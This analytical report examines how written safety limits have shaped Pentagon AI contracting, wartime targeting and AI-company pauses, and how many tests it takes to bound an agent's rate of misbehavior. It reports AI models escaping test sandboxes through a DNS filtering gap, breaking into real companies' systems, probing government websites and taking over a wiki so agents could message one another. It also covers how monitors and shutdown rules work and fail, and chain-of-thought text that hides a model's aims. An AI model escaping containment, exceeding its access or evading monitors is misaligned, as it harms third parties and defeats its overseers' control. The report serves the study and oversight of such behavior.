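In fall 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Chief executive Dario Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Anthropic also argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Its other concern about surveillance was misbehavior in the strict sense, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

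Hegseth's January strategy then made "any lawful use" a required term in AI contracts. On February 24, 2026, he met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

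Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

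### The court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two different laws. The cases have gone in opposite directions.

The California case concerned a law that Congress passed to protect military systems from adversaries who might sabotage them. The law requires the secretary to determine in writing, before excluding a supplier, that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. The department's reasons consisted of a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation.

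On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that nothing in the record showed which less intrusive measures the department had considered. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

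Because Congress had specified what the secretary must establish and required written reasons, a judge could see what was missing. The strategy places no such requirements on the Barrier Removal Board, so a court reviewing one of its waivers might have much less to examine.

The other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned a 2018 law on supply chain security. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation, citing "an active military conflict". At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

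The court upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

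### Who sets the tolerance

The department found other suppliers quickly. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Hegseth's announcement on February 27, and by May eight companies had agreements to put AI on classified networks. Some government agencies still adopted Anthropic's technology, according to news reports that the California court cited in its ruling. The reports indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, the company's new model, in the spring.

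The department holds that it alone decides, within the law, how much risk to take with AI. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, senior fellow Joel Thayer defends this view, arguing that a company may decline the government's business but can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's terms of service.

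That is a good reason for the government to set the limit, but it doesn't determine what the limit should be. Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. The department could have specified how reliable Claude had to be and how to test it. In public, it answered that the choice wasn't Anthropic's to make. Directive 3000.09 would still apply if the military built Claude into an autonomous weapon, but it doesn't give a numerical reliability requirement either.

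Anthropic also didn't publicly specify an error rate at which it would lift its limits, which excluded two whole categories of use.

Excluding Anthropic also did not reduce the risk that troops would rely on an unpredictable model. If unpredictability alone had been grounds for exclusion, the military would have had to exclude the other eight suppliers too. The designation changed which companies' models the military could buy and gave the remaining suppliers a reason to keep doubts about reliability out of their contracts.

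The case also produced the clearest evidence that the military tests AI before using it. The California court found that cloud providers and the department evaluated each new Claude model before approving it for operations. They ran it on prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its results with those of other models and people. Anthropic did not run or supervise these evaluations. The pass marks aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how many mistakes a model could make and still pass.

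### AI in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after Hegseth announced his ban on Anthropic. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that American forces were using various AI tools to sift large amounts of data in seconds. He said people made the final decisions about what to strike.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Claude was among these tools. The ban allowed this because it gave the military six months to replace Claude. But it meant commanders were relying in combat on a product their department was about to label a security risk.

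The military has confirmed that it used AI to help process intelligence, but it has not published how many possible targets the tools identified, how many of these were rejected by people, or how many later proved wrong. Without those figures, nobody outside the military can calculate an error rate or know whether commanders had set a limit for it.

On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed more than 100 people. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had pointed to outdated targeting data. That doesn't establish that AI helped select the school, since people can misread old data without software. This uncertainty is another reason for a limit to cover wrongful strikes from any cause.

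### The reported error rate in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call reported that the Israeli army had accepted a specific error rate from a system called Lavender, which it used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. They cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the report, Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people.

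According to the officers, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names early in the war and found the system right about 90% of the time. The army then approved it for wide use. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm the person was male.

If the 10% error rate had held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them would have been marked wrongly. That figure doesn't estimate wrongful deaths, because the army didn't strike everyone on the list. The rate also excludes bystanders, whom even a strike on a correctly identified militant could kill.

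The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

The officers' accounts are detailed and broadly consistent, but outsiders can't inspect the system or the sample. The denial is also compatible with part of those accounts, since software officially described as a database could still function as a target list if analysts rarely questioned it.

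If the officers are right, the army had a measured error rate that someone judged good enough, which the published American texts lack. But people can use such a rate to justify lax use as easily as to prevent it. By these accounts, the army treated the 90% figure as a reason to check each name less carefully, and no rule required it to stop if the rate got worse. The mistakes would mostly count as ordinary errors rather than misbehavior.

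### How far the evidence goes

The push for speed and freedom of use has changed behavior, most clearly in contracting. Hegseth made an "any lawful use" clause mandatory in contracts, set a deadline and punished the company that refused. But no public evidence ties his sentence about imperfect alignment to a decision to field a system that was known to misbehave.

The safety rules seem to have had some effect, since the department tested new Claude models and most of the organizations that GAO surveyed had begun to set up oversight. But there is no known case of an official stopping a military AI system because it failed too often. Given its staffing figures, the department would probably have trouble finding such failures.

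There isn't enough public evidence to tell whether the rules have constrained autonomous weapons, the Barrier Removal Board or wartime targeting. The department could provide it without revealing any weapon's weaknesses by publishing yearly totals of refusals and waivers, with a general reason for each decision.

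## Whether the company statements have changed decisions

AI companies have left a fuller public record than the armed forces, because they announced several pauses and restricted releases themselves. The best evidence that a written limit affects decisions would be a decision that went against the company's interests, that the limit required, and that nothing else explains. Two decisions come close: Anthropic's stricter protections for a model in May 2025, and OpenAI's slowdown of a model called Astra in August 2026. Most of the other decisions followed an incident or a judgment that no written rule required.

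### Thresholds that companies couldn't rule out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its ASL-3 protections, which are meant to withstand sophisticated attackers other than governments. Its earlier models had all run under the weaker ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves.

Anthropic's policy required the stricter protections for Opus 4 even though the company had not established that the model needed them. The policy applied them to any model that the company couldn't yet show was far enough below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50 on a test, and testers know only that a model's true score is between 35 and 55. A rule that required proof of danger would let the company release the model with the old protections, but Anthropic's rule required the new ones until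 the company could show that the score was safely low.

Anthropic's written policy is the best explanation for its decision to activate AI Safety Level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4, since no known incident prompted it. The protections didn't delay the model because Anthropic had started early. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began the work when its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them. If it had waited, it might have had to choose between delaying Opus 4 and breaking its own policy.

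OpenAI faced similar uncertainty about Astra, then unreleased. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. By September 1 it had enough evidence to conclude that Astra had reached that level, a rating OpenAI had never given a model before. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

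OpenAI slowed work on Astra until it had safeguards in place, because its framework requires them for a Critical model even during development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Another OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup, but Astra was not involved. The Critical threshold therefore explains the slowdown better than the break-in does, although the break-in may have made OpenAI more cautious when it interpreted Astra's tests.

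OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the slowdown came with "great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number of research jobs involving Astra or hacking were still on hold on August 18. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it was checking.

But OpenAI ran the tests, interpreted them and decided when the safeguards were good enough to end the slowdown. An aircraft maker, by contrast, can't lift the grounding of its own planes. OpenAI also told the White House about the delay voluntarily.

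### Restraint that no threshold required

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations to find and fix flaws in their software. The research group Epoch AI found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026).

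Anthropic's policy has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, sabotage and automated research, but none for hacking. The April restriction was therefore a judgment made at the time, and outsiders couldn't tell what would end it. On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The two-month delay was short for a public release, but it gave defenders a chance to repair software before many more people had access to such a model.

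OpenAI made a comparable decision about a model it was using internally. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. In limited, monitored use, staff saw unwanted behavior that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on that behavior, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring.

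A capability threshold would not have caught this problem, because the problem was how the model behaved. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing and for describing the pause in detail. But he objected that the industry now expects models to be misaligned and responds only when the misalignment interferes with a planned deployment. He argues that when a model gets around its restrictions to finish a task, better monitoring does not fix the underlying fault.

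### How an incident and a threshold combined in August

OpenAI stopped or limited different kinds of work at different times in 2026, and the order helps to separate the causes:

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI stopped or limited |
|---|---|---|
| July | A model broke into Hugging Face's systems | Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| August 7 | OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical | Development of Astra |
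| August 18 | OpenAI announced new safeguards and a two-week pause | Some training of models intended for release, and its largest planned run |
| September 1 | OpenAI rated Astra Critical | Full access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities |
| September 20 | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |

The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model. The model escaped its isolated environment and compromised accounts across four services. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in late September that it was still the most severe event the company had seen.

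OpenAI halted the tool-using runs immediately after the break-in, before it had reached any conclusion about Astra, so the break-in caused that halt. The cause of the two-week pause is less clear. That pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI attributes its slower pace to both the break-in and the evidence about Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company insisted that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

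The framework can explain the restrictions on Astra, but it didn't require a pause in training models below the Critical level. OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen and attack its own research environments, which suggests it was mainly repairing weaknesses the incident had exposed. Smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI didn't announce the pause until August 18, apparently after it had ended.

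Anthropic distinguished itself from OpenAI, telling Axios that its commitment to scaling AI safely had not changed and that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behavior that might require such a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). This reply is weak when applied to testing, because three weeks earlier Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into real organizations during tests it had deliberately run without the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

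OpenAI also wrote a more usable rule in August. The company aims for its monitoring system to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule specifies the trigger, the time limit, who is responsible and what they should do, and applying it doesn't require agreement about how capable the model is.

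Part of the monitoring relies on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Research, including work by Anthropic scientists, has shown that this text doesn't always reflect a model's real aims (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to avoid teaching models to hide their intentions in the chain of thought.

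### The September escape and the 30-minute rule

On September 20, an OpenAI research model was trying to answer a question in an environment that was supposed to be offline. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used that gap to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later.

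The detector worked, but the automatic shutdown then failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). That is five times as long as the August rule allowed staff to investigate.

On September 25, OpenAI announced that it had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, though nobody had asked them to.

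The escape caused this pause. OpenAI's framework had no threshold for a model escaping its training environment, and no government ordered the company to stop. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

OpenAI proposed a more general rule on September 28, when the pause was already in force. Companies would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

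OpenAI had said it would resume work "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It resumed on October 1. Frontier training no longer had internet access, and the company decided to start a new run with changes to its alignment training instead of continuing to train the model that had escaped. These changes were substantial, but an outsider could not check whether OpenAI was "confident".

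OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. On October 22, three weeks after training resumed, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several more vulnerabilities, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

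A good search of any complex system will find weaknesses, so finding new ones doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too soon. But the company had not published what number or severity of weaknesses would keep training on hold. It did fix the fault that had mattered most in September. By November, OpenAI could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, though someone still has to give that order.

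### Tests that reached real companies

The review that found Anthropic's first three break-ins covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The break-ins took place in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which they must break into another machine and retrieve hidden information. An outside testing company, Irregular, ran the environment, and TechSpot attributes the open internet connection partly to a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic. By September 9, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

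Other developers had similar failures. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported one at Meta, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported that Google's model had entered three companies' systems. Meta and Google confirmed the intrusions.

Anthropic called its own cases a "failure of operational security" and conceded that its models were not "perfectly aligned". Engineers could fix the security failure by closing the open connection, but that would not correct the models' behavior. Anthropic judged that behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

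The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorized actions online. This incident makes the open connection a less complete explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company was analyzing that case along with its own.

These incidents reveal a gap in capability thresholds. To find out whether a model has crossed one, testers often switch off its safeguards to see everything it can do. A company that follows its policy will therefore run its most capable models in their least restricted form. Before 2026, the companies' frameworks focused much more on what happened after release. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and test that used tools.

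The changes that followed were mostly new security measures and investigation. Anthropic hired METR to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with METR's investigators. This is stronger scrutiny than an internal review, but Anthropic arranged it after the incidents, and no policy had required it.

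### A definition that didn't arrive

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. When the company released Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, its policy still had no public definition of ASL-4, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out.

Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision no longer required the company to define future levels in advance. It also said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 with Opus 4.

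The reply reasonably describes the rules in force. A company can test whether a model falls short of a higher ability level before deciding which protections that level would need. But the original promise was useful because it would have forced Anthropic to decide on those protections before it had a finished model to sell. Anthropic removed the deadline before it arrived, so it could release the model on time without breaking its current policy.

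### Critics outside and inside the companies

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported the charge that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitment to pause. The signers ranged from AI safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

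The complaint about the pause is accurate, and Anthropic still answers it with the collective action argument it made in February. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview less than two months after dropping the commitment, so its restraint did not depend entirely on the old rule, but it now depends more on what executives decide in each case.

Some of the criticism came from employees. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the risk of extinction within a decade, but judged current models to be low-risk (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026).

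Those two judgments are compatible if most of the danger comes from future models. But a 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, which is 100 times the highest yearly risk of death that British regulators would let a large industrial plant impose on any member of the public. A company that assesses only its current models could honestly report a low risk every few months while moving toward a level of risk that almost nobody would accept.

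David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken." OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). The pauses support that reply, since OpenAI stopped valuable work at least twice in three months. The failed shutdown also gives Robinson's criticism some support, because it came only a month after the company announced its 30-minute rule. Neither proves much about the culture, which people outside the company can't observe.

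### What the companies don't have to reveal

Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, which sometimes disclose it late. In June, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. The authorities learned of it in September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw individual patients' records. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes another case, in which a model took over a wiki page so that agents could leave messages for one another. OpenAI didn't disclose this incident while it was dealing with the Hugging Face break-in, where its agents had done much the same thing. The company has since introduced a framework for reporting such incidents, and by late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

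Comparing companies by the number of incidents they disclose would penalize those that search harder for them. Anthropic published its first three incidents after OpenAI's disclosure and a review of its own transcripts. A developer that never carried out such a review could truthfully report that it knew of no break-ins.

Decisions not to release a model are even harder to see. If a company abandons a model after a bad test and applies what it learned to the next one, customers notice only that the next one took longer. The public knows about the training run that Anthropic postponed this fall because the company's chief executive chose to mention it.

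Rules can also affect a company's work before a model reaches a threshold, as the early preparation for ASL-3 shows. Anthropic had the protections in place by the time Opus 4 was ready, and the release went ahead. The policy had changed how staff spent their time before the release, an effect that a count of delays would miss.

Other biases make the companies look more careful than they are. When a company announces that a model is too dangerous for general release, it also advertises how capable the model is. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards selling AI for defense against hackers as a critical source of revenue. When OpenAI limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a handful of partners, it reduced the risk of misuse and gave potential customers a reason to want access.

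Outsiders with access to internal records could help separate these motives. In November, OpenAI began hosting assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for the assessors' conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Transluce had already shown the value of outside scrutiny in September, when it reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. Assessors inside the company could try to find out how often staff asked to stop a run or delay a model and how often managers refused, which no press release discloses.

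## What tests can show about how often AI systems misbehave

With a few thousand simulated tasks, testers can already tell whether an AI agent breaks a particular rule more than about once in 1,000 tasks of that kind. But testing alone can't confirm that the rate is below one in a billion, the limit that regulators use for catastrophic failures in airliners. A test result also applies only to the conditions the testers chose, which are often much harder than ordinary use.

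### Agents in a weakened sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests what its Claude models do when that isolation is flawed. The test, called Siren, gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help the model finish.

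*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic built 26 weakened sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. For example, an agent might have to do ordinary maintenance while a useful file or password sits just outside its sandbox. The instructions may stress urgency or ask the agent to search for something, but they never tell it to leave the sandbox or permit it to use anything outside it. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the weak one to protect real systems. The models run without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products.

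*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports results that Anthropic published in November. Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. If each model faced about 1,700 scenarios, the margin of error on the two low figures is roughly 0.8 percentage points. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% could therefore be due to chance, but the drop from 39% is too large for chance to explain.

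The rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. 杨 reports that Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used outside resources without reasonable authorization in 0.6% to 1.6%. The 3.1% and 3.3% figures seem to fall in between because they count every use of outside resources, justified or not. If a buyer set a limit of 2% without defining failure, Mythos 5.2 could pass or fail on the same results.

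Anthropic has no known public ceiling for any of these rates. O'Rahilly and Kaviani say that the company runs Siren on new models before deployment to identify concerning behavior and decide what to address. That is a good use of a test and doesn't require a pass mark, but without one, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have held Mythos 5.2 back at a rate of 10%, or at 39%.

### How Anthropic arrived at "low"

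Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" in its August risk report, which covered Mythos 5. It kept that rating in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, and again for Mythos 5.2 in November. The rating stayed the same for models whose rates in the sandbox test differed by a factor of about 12.

That isn't necessarily a mistake, since an agent that opens a forbidden file is far from causing a catastrophe. But it means the rating doesn't follow from the measured rate. Anthropic had earlier rated the risk "very low" and raised it to "low" because of uncertainty after the year's incidents.

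The August report claims that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this on four narrower claims about its experience with earlier models, its experiments with adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. It rates misalignment as "unlikely" on two of these grounds and only "somewhat unlikely" on the other two.

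Whether four moderate claims justify a strong one depends on how independent their evidence is. Suppose each line of evidence would miss a severely misaligned model 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, all four would miss it about 0.8% of the time. If all four miss the same models, the figure is 30%.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, says Anthropic bases these ratings on "vibes", gathering a lot of data and then making a judgment. He still tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low, and thinks the method usually leads to good decisions. Judgment is hard to avoid when nobody has seen the catastrophe in question, but without a stated limit it can't show that a model has failed.

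### From a hard scenario to ordinary use

In every Siren scenario, the sandbox has a hole and something useful lies beyond it. The 3.1% figure therefore measures how often agents exploit the hole when they are in that situation. To estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use, an engineer would also need to know how often agents end up in such a situation.

Suppose customers give Mythos 5.2 10 million tasks a day, and one task in 10,000 takes place in a leaky sandbox with something tempting outside. At the test's rate of 3.1%, the model would use outside resources about 31 times a day. If one task in 100 involved such a sandbox, it would do so 3,100 times a day. Siren can't show how common these sandboxes are in real use, because the testers put a hole in every one. 杨 notes that Anthropic itself warns against reading the results as probabilities in real use.

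Incident counts are also hard to convert into meaningful rates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a British hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found four break-ins. Dividing four by 481 million would give a reassuring rate with little meaning, because many of those transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking.

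Monitoring actual use gives a more relevant rate. Anthropic found some unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1, all aimed at finishing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). If a model produced 10 million completions a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean 1,000 unwanted actions daily, not counting any that monitoring missed.

Models often suspect that they are being tested, so their behavior in tests is weaker evidence of how they behave in real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the company should estimate how much this suspicion changes models' behavior.

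### What a single try can hide

Testers who run each scenario once can also miss inconsistency. Suppose two models each score 97% on a single try. One gets the same 3% of questions wrong every time, and the other has a 3% chance of getting any question wrong. Over five tries, the predictable model still answers 97% of the questions correctly every time, but the erratic one does so for only 86%. Engineers could keep the predictable model away from the tasks it fails, but they would need to check all of the erratic model's work.

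Testers can tell the two models apart by repeating each question. A city that pays the same suppliers monthly has good reason to ask testers to do this, because its payment agent has to follow the rules every month.

### How many clean trials a limit needs

Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability *p* on each task, and the tasks are independent. The chance of completing *n* tasks without a violation is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest violation rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set that chance equal to 5%:

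(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system completes *n* test tasks without misbehaving, the 95% upper bound on its misbehavior rate is very close to 3/*n* when that bound is small. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean run of *n* tasks would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Independent trials with no failures | Failure rate they can rule out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |
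| 300,000 | Above one in 100,000 |
| 3 million | Above one in a million |
| 3 billion | Above one in a billion |

The rule also helps interpret a result of zero. Anthropic tried three protections together in Siren: clearer instructions about the sandbox, a tool for reporting holes in it, and a system that checks an agent's actions before they run. 杨 reports that unauthorized use then fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. This is a strong result, but if each of the five models had no unauthorized use in 1,700 independent scenarios, its true rate in such scenarios could still be as high as 0.18%, or about one in 570.

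Each failure increases the number of trials needed. To support a limit of 1%, a tester needs about 300 trials with no failures, 474 with one failure or 630 with two. The tester also has to choose the number of trials in advance. An agent that breaks a rule in exactly 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without breaking it. If its developer runs the test 14 times, making small changes between runs that don't help, the chance of at least one run with no failures is about 50%. A developer who reported only that run would seem to have met the limit.

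### Small rates over many actions

Even a small failure rate adds up when an agent takes many actions to complete a task. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule on each action, it has a 63% chance of breaking a rule at least once in 1,000 actions (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

To keep that chance below 1% for the whole task, the agent could break a rule no more than about once in 100,000 actions. An agent whose actions were 99.9% safe would break rules about 100 times as often as that.

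This calculation assumes that violations occur independently. In practice they may come in bursts, because an agent that starts working around a restriction will probably take several forbidden steps in a row. If violations still averaged one per 1,000 actions but always came in bursts of ten, only about 10% of 1,000-action tasks would contain any, though those tasks would go more badly wrong. A limit per action and a limit per task can therefore lead to different verdicts on the same agent.

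### When trials aren't independent

Testers often produce thousands of scenarios by varying a few templates. Suppose a test has 3,000 scenarios, made from 30 templates with 100 small variations each. If the agent's behavior depends almost entirely on the template, the test amounts to 30 independent trials. If the agent never misbehaved, the test would then support an upper limit of about 10% on its rate of misbehavior, not 0.1%. Siren's 1,700 scenarios use 26 sandboxes, so they may also amount to fewer than 1,700 independent trials.

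Flaws that every copy of a model shares can cause a larger mistake in estimating how often it misbehaves. Imagine that a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and that each copy misbehaves on an average of one day in 1,000. If the copies fail independently, about one misbehaves each day, and the company soon notices. But suppose they all misbehave together, on an average of one day in 1,000, because of a rare event such as an unusual date format. The company then has a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong in a 300-day trial. It would have 300,000 days of agent work without misbehavior, which would seem to show that each copy misbehaves on at most one day in 100,000, when the true rate is 100 times higher.

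The 3/*n* rule assumes that the system stays the same, so updates limit how much evidence a team can use. A team that runs 10,000 trials a day and receives a new model every 30 days can collect at most 300,000 trials on each version. Even if it finds no misbehavior, it can't support an upper limit stricter than one in 100,000 unless it has good reasons to carry evidence over from the previous version.

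The reasons for an improvement can be hard to find. Unauthorized use in Siren fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and then to 1.6% or less for Anthropic's newest models, according to 杨. Anthropic suspects that training on respecting boundaries helped, but it hasn't fully established why the models improved. Without knowing the cause, nobody can assume the next model will keep the improvement.

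Changing a model's instructions can change how often it misbehaves, even if the model itself is not updated. When Anthropic told its models what kind of sandbox they were in, what they could access, and that they should stop and report if they lacked permission, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96%. A measured rate therefore applies only to a model with the instructions and tools used in the test, and a customer who rewrites the instructions needs a new test.

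### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

Butler and Finelli examined this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and argued that nobody could run enough tests to establish the failure rates that aviation requires. By the 3/*n* rule, showing with 95% confidence that software fails less than once per billion flight hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is more than 340,000 years of nonstop flight for one aircraft, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

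Butler and Finelli argued that redundancy does not remove the need for an infeasible amount of testing. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent, but proving independence would also take an infeasible amount of evidence.

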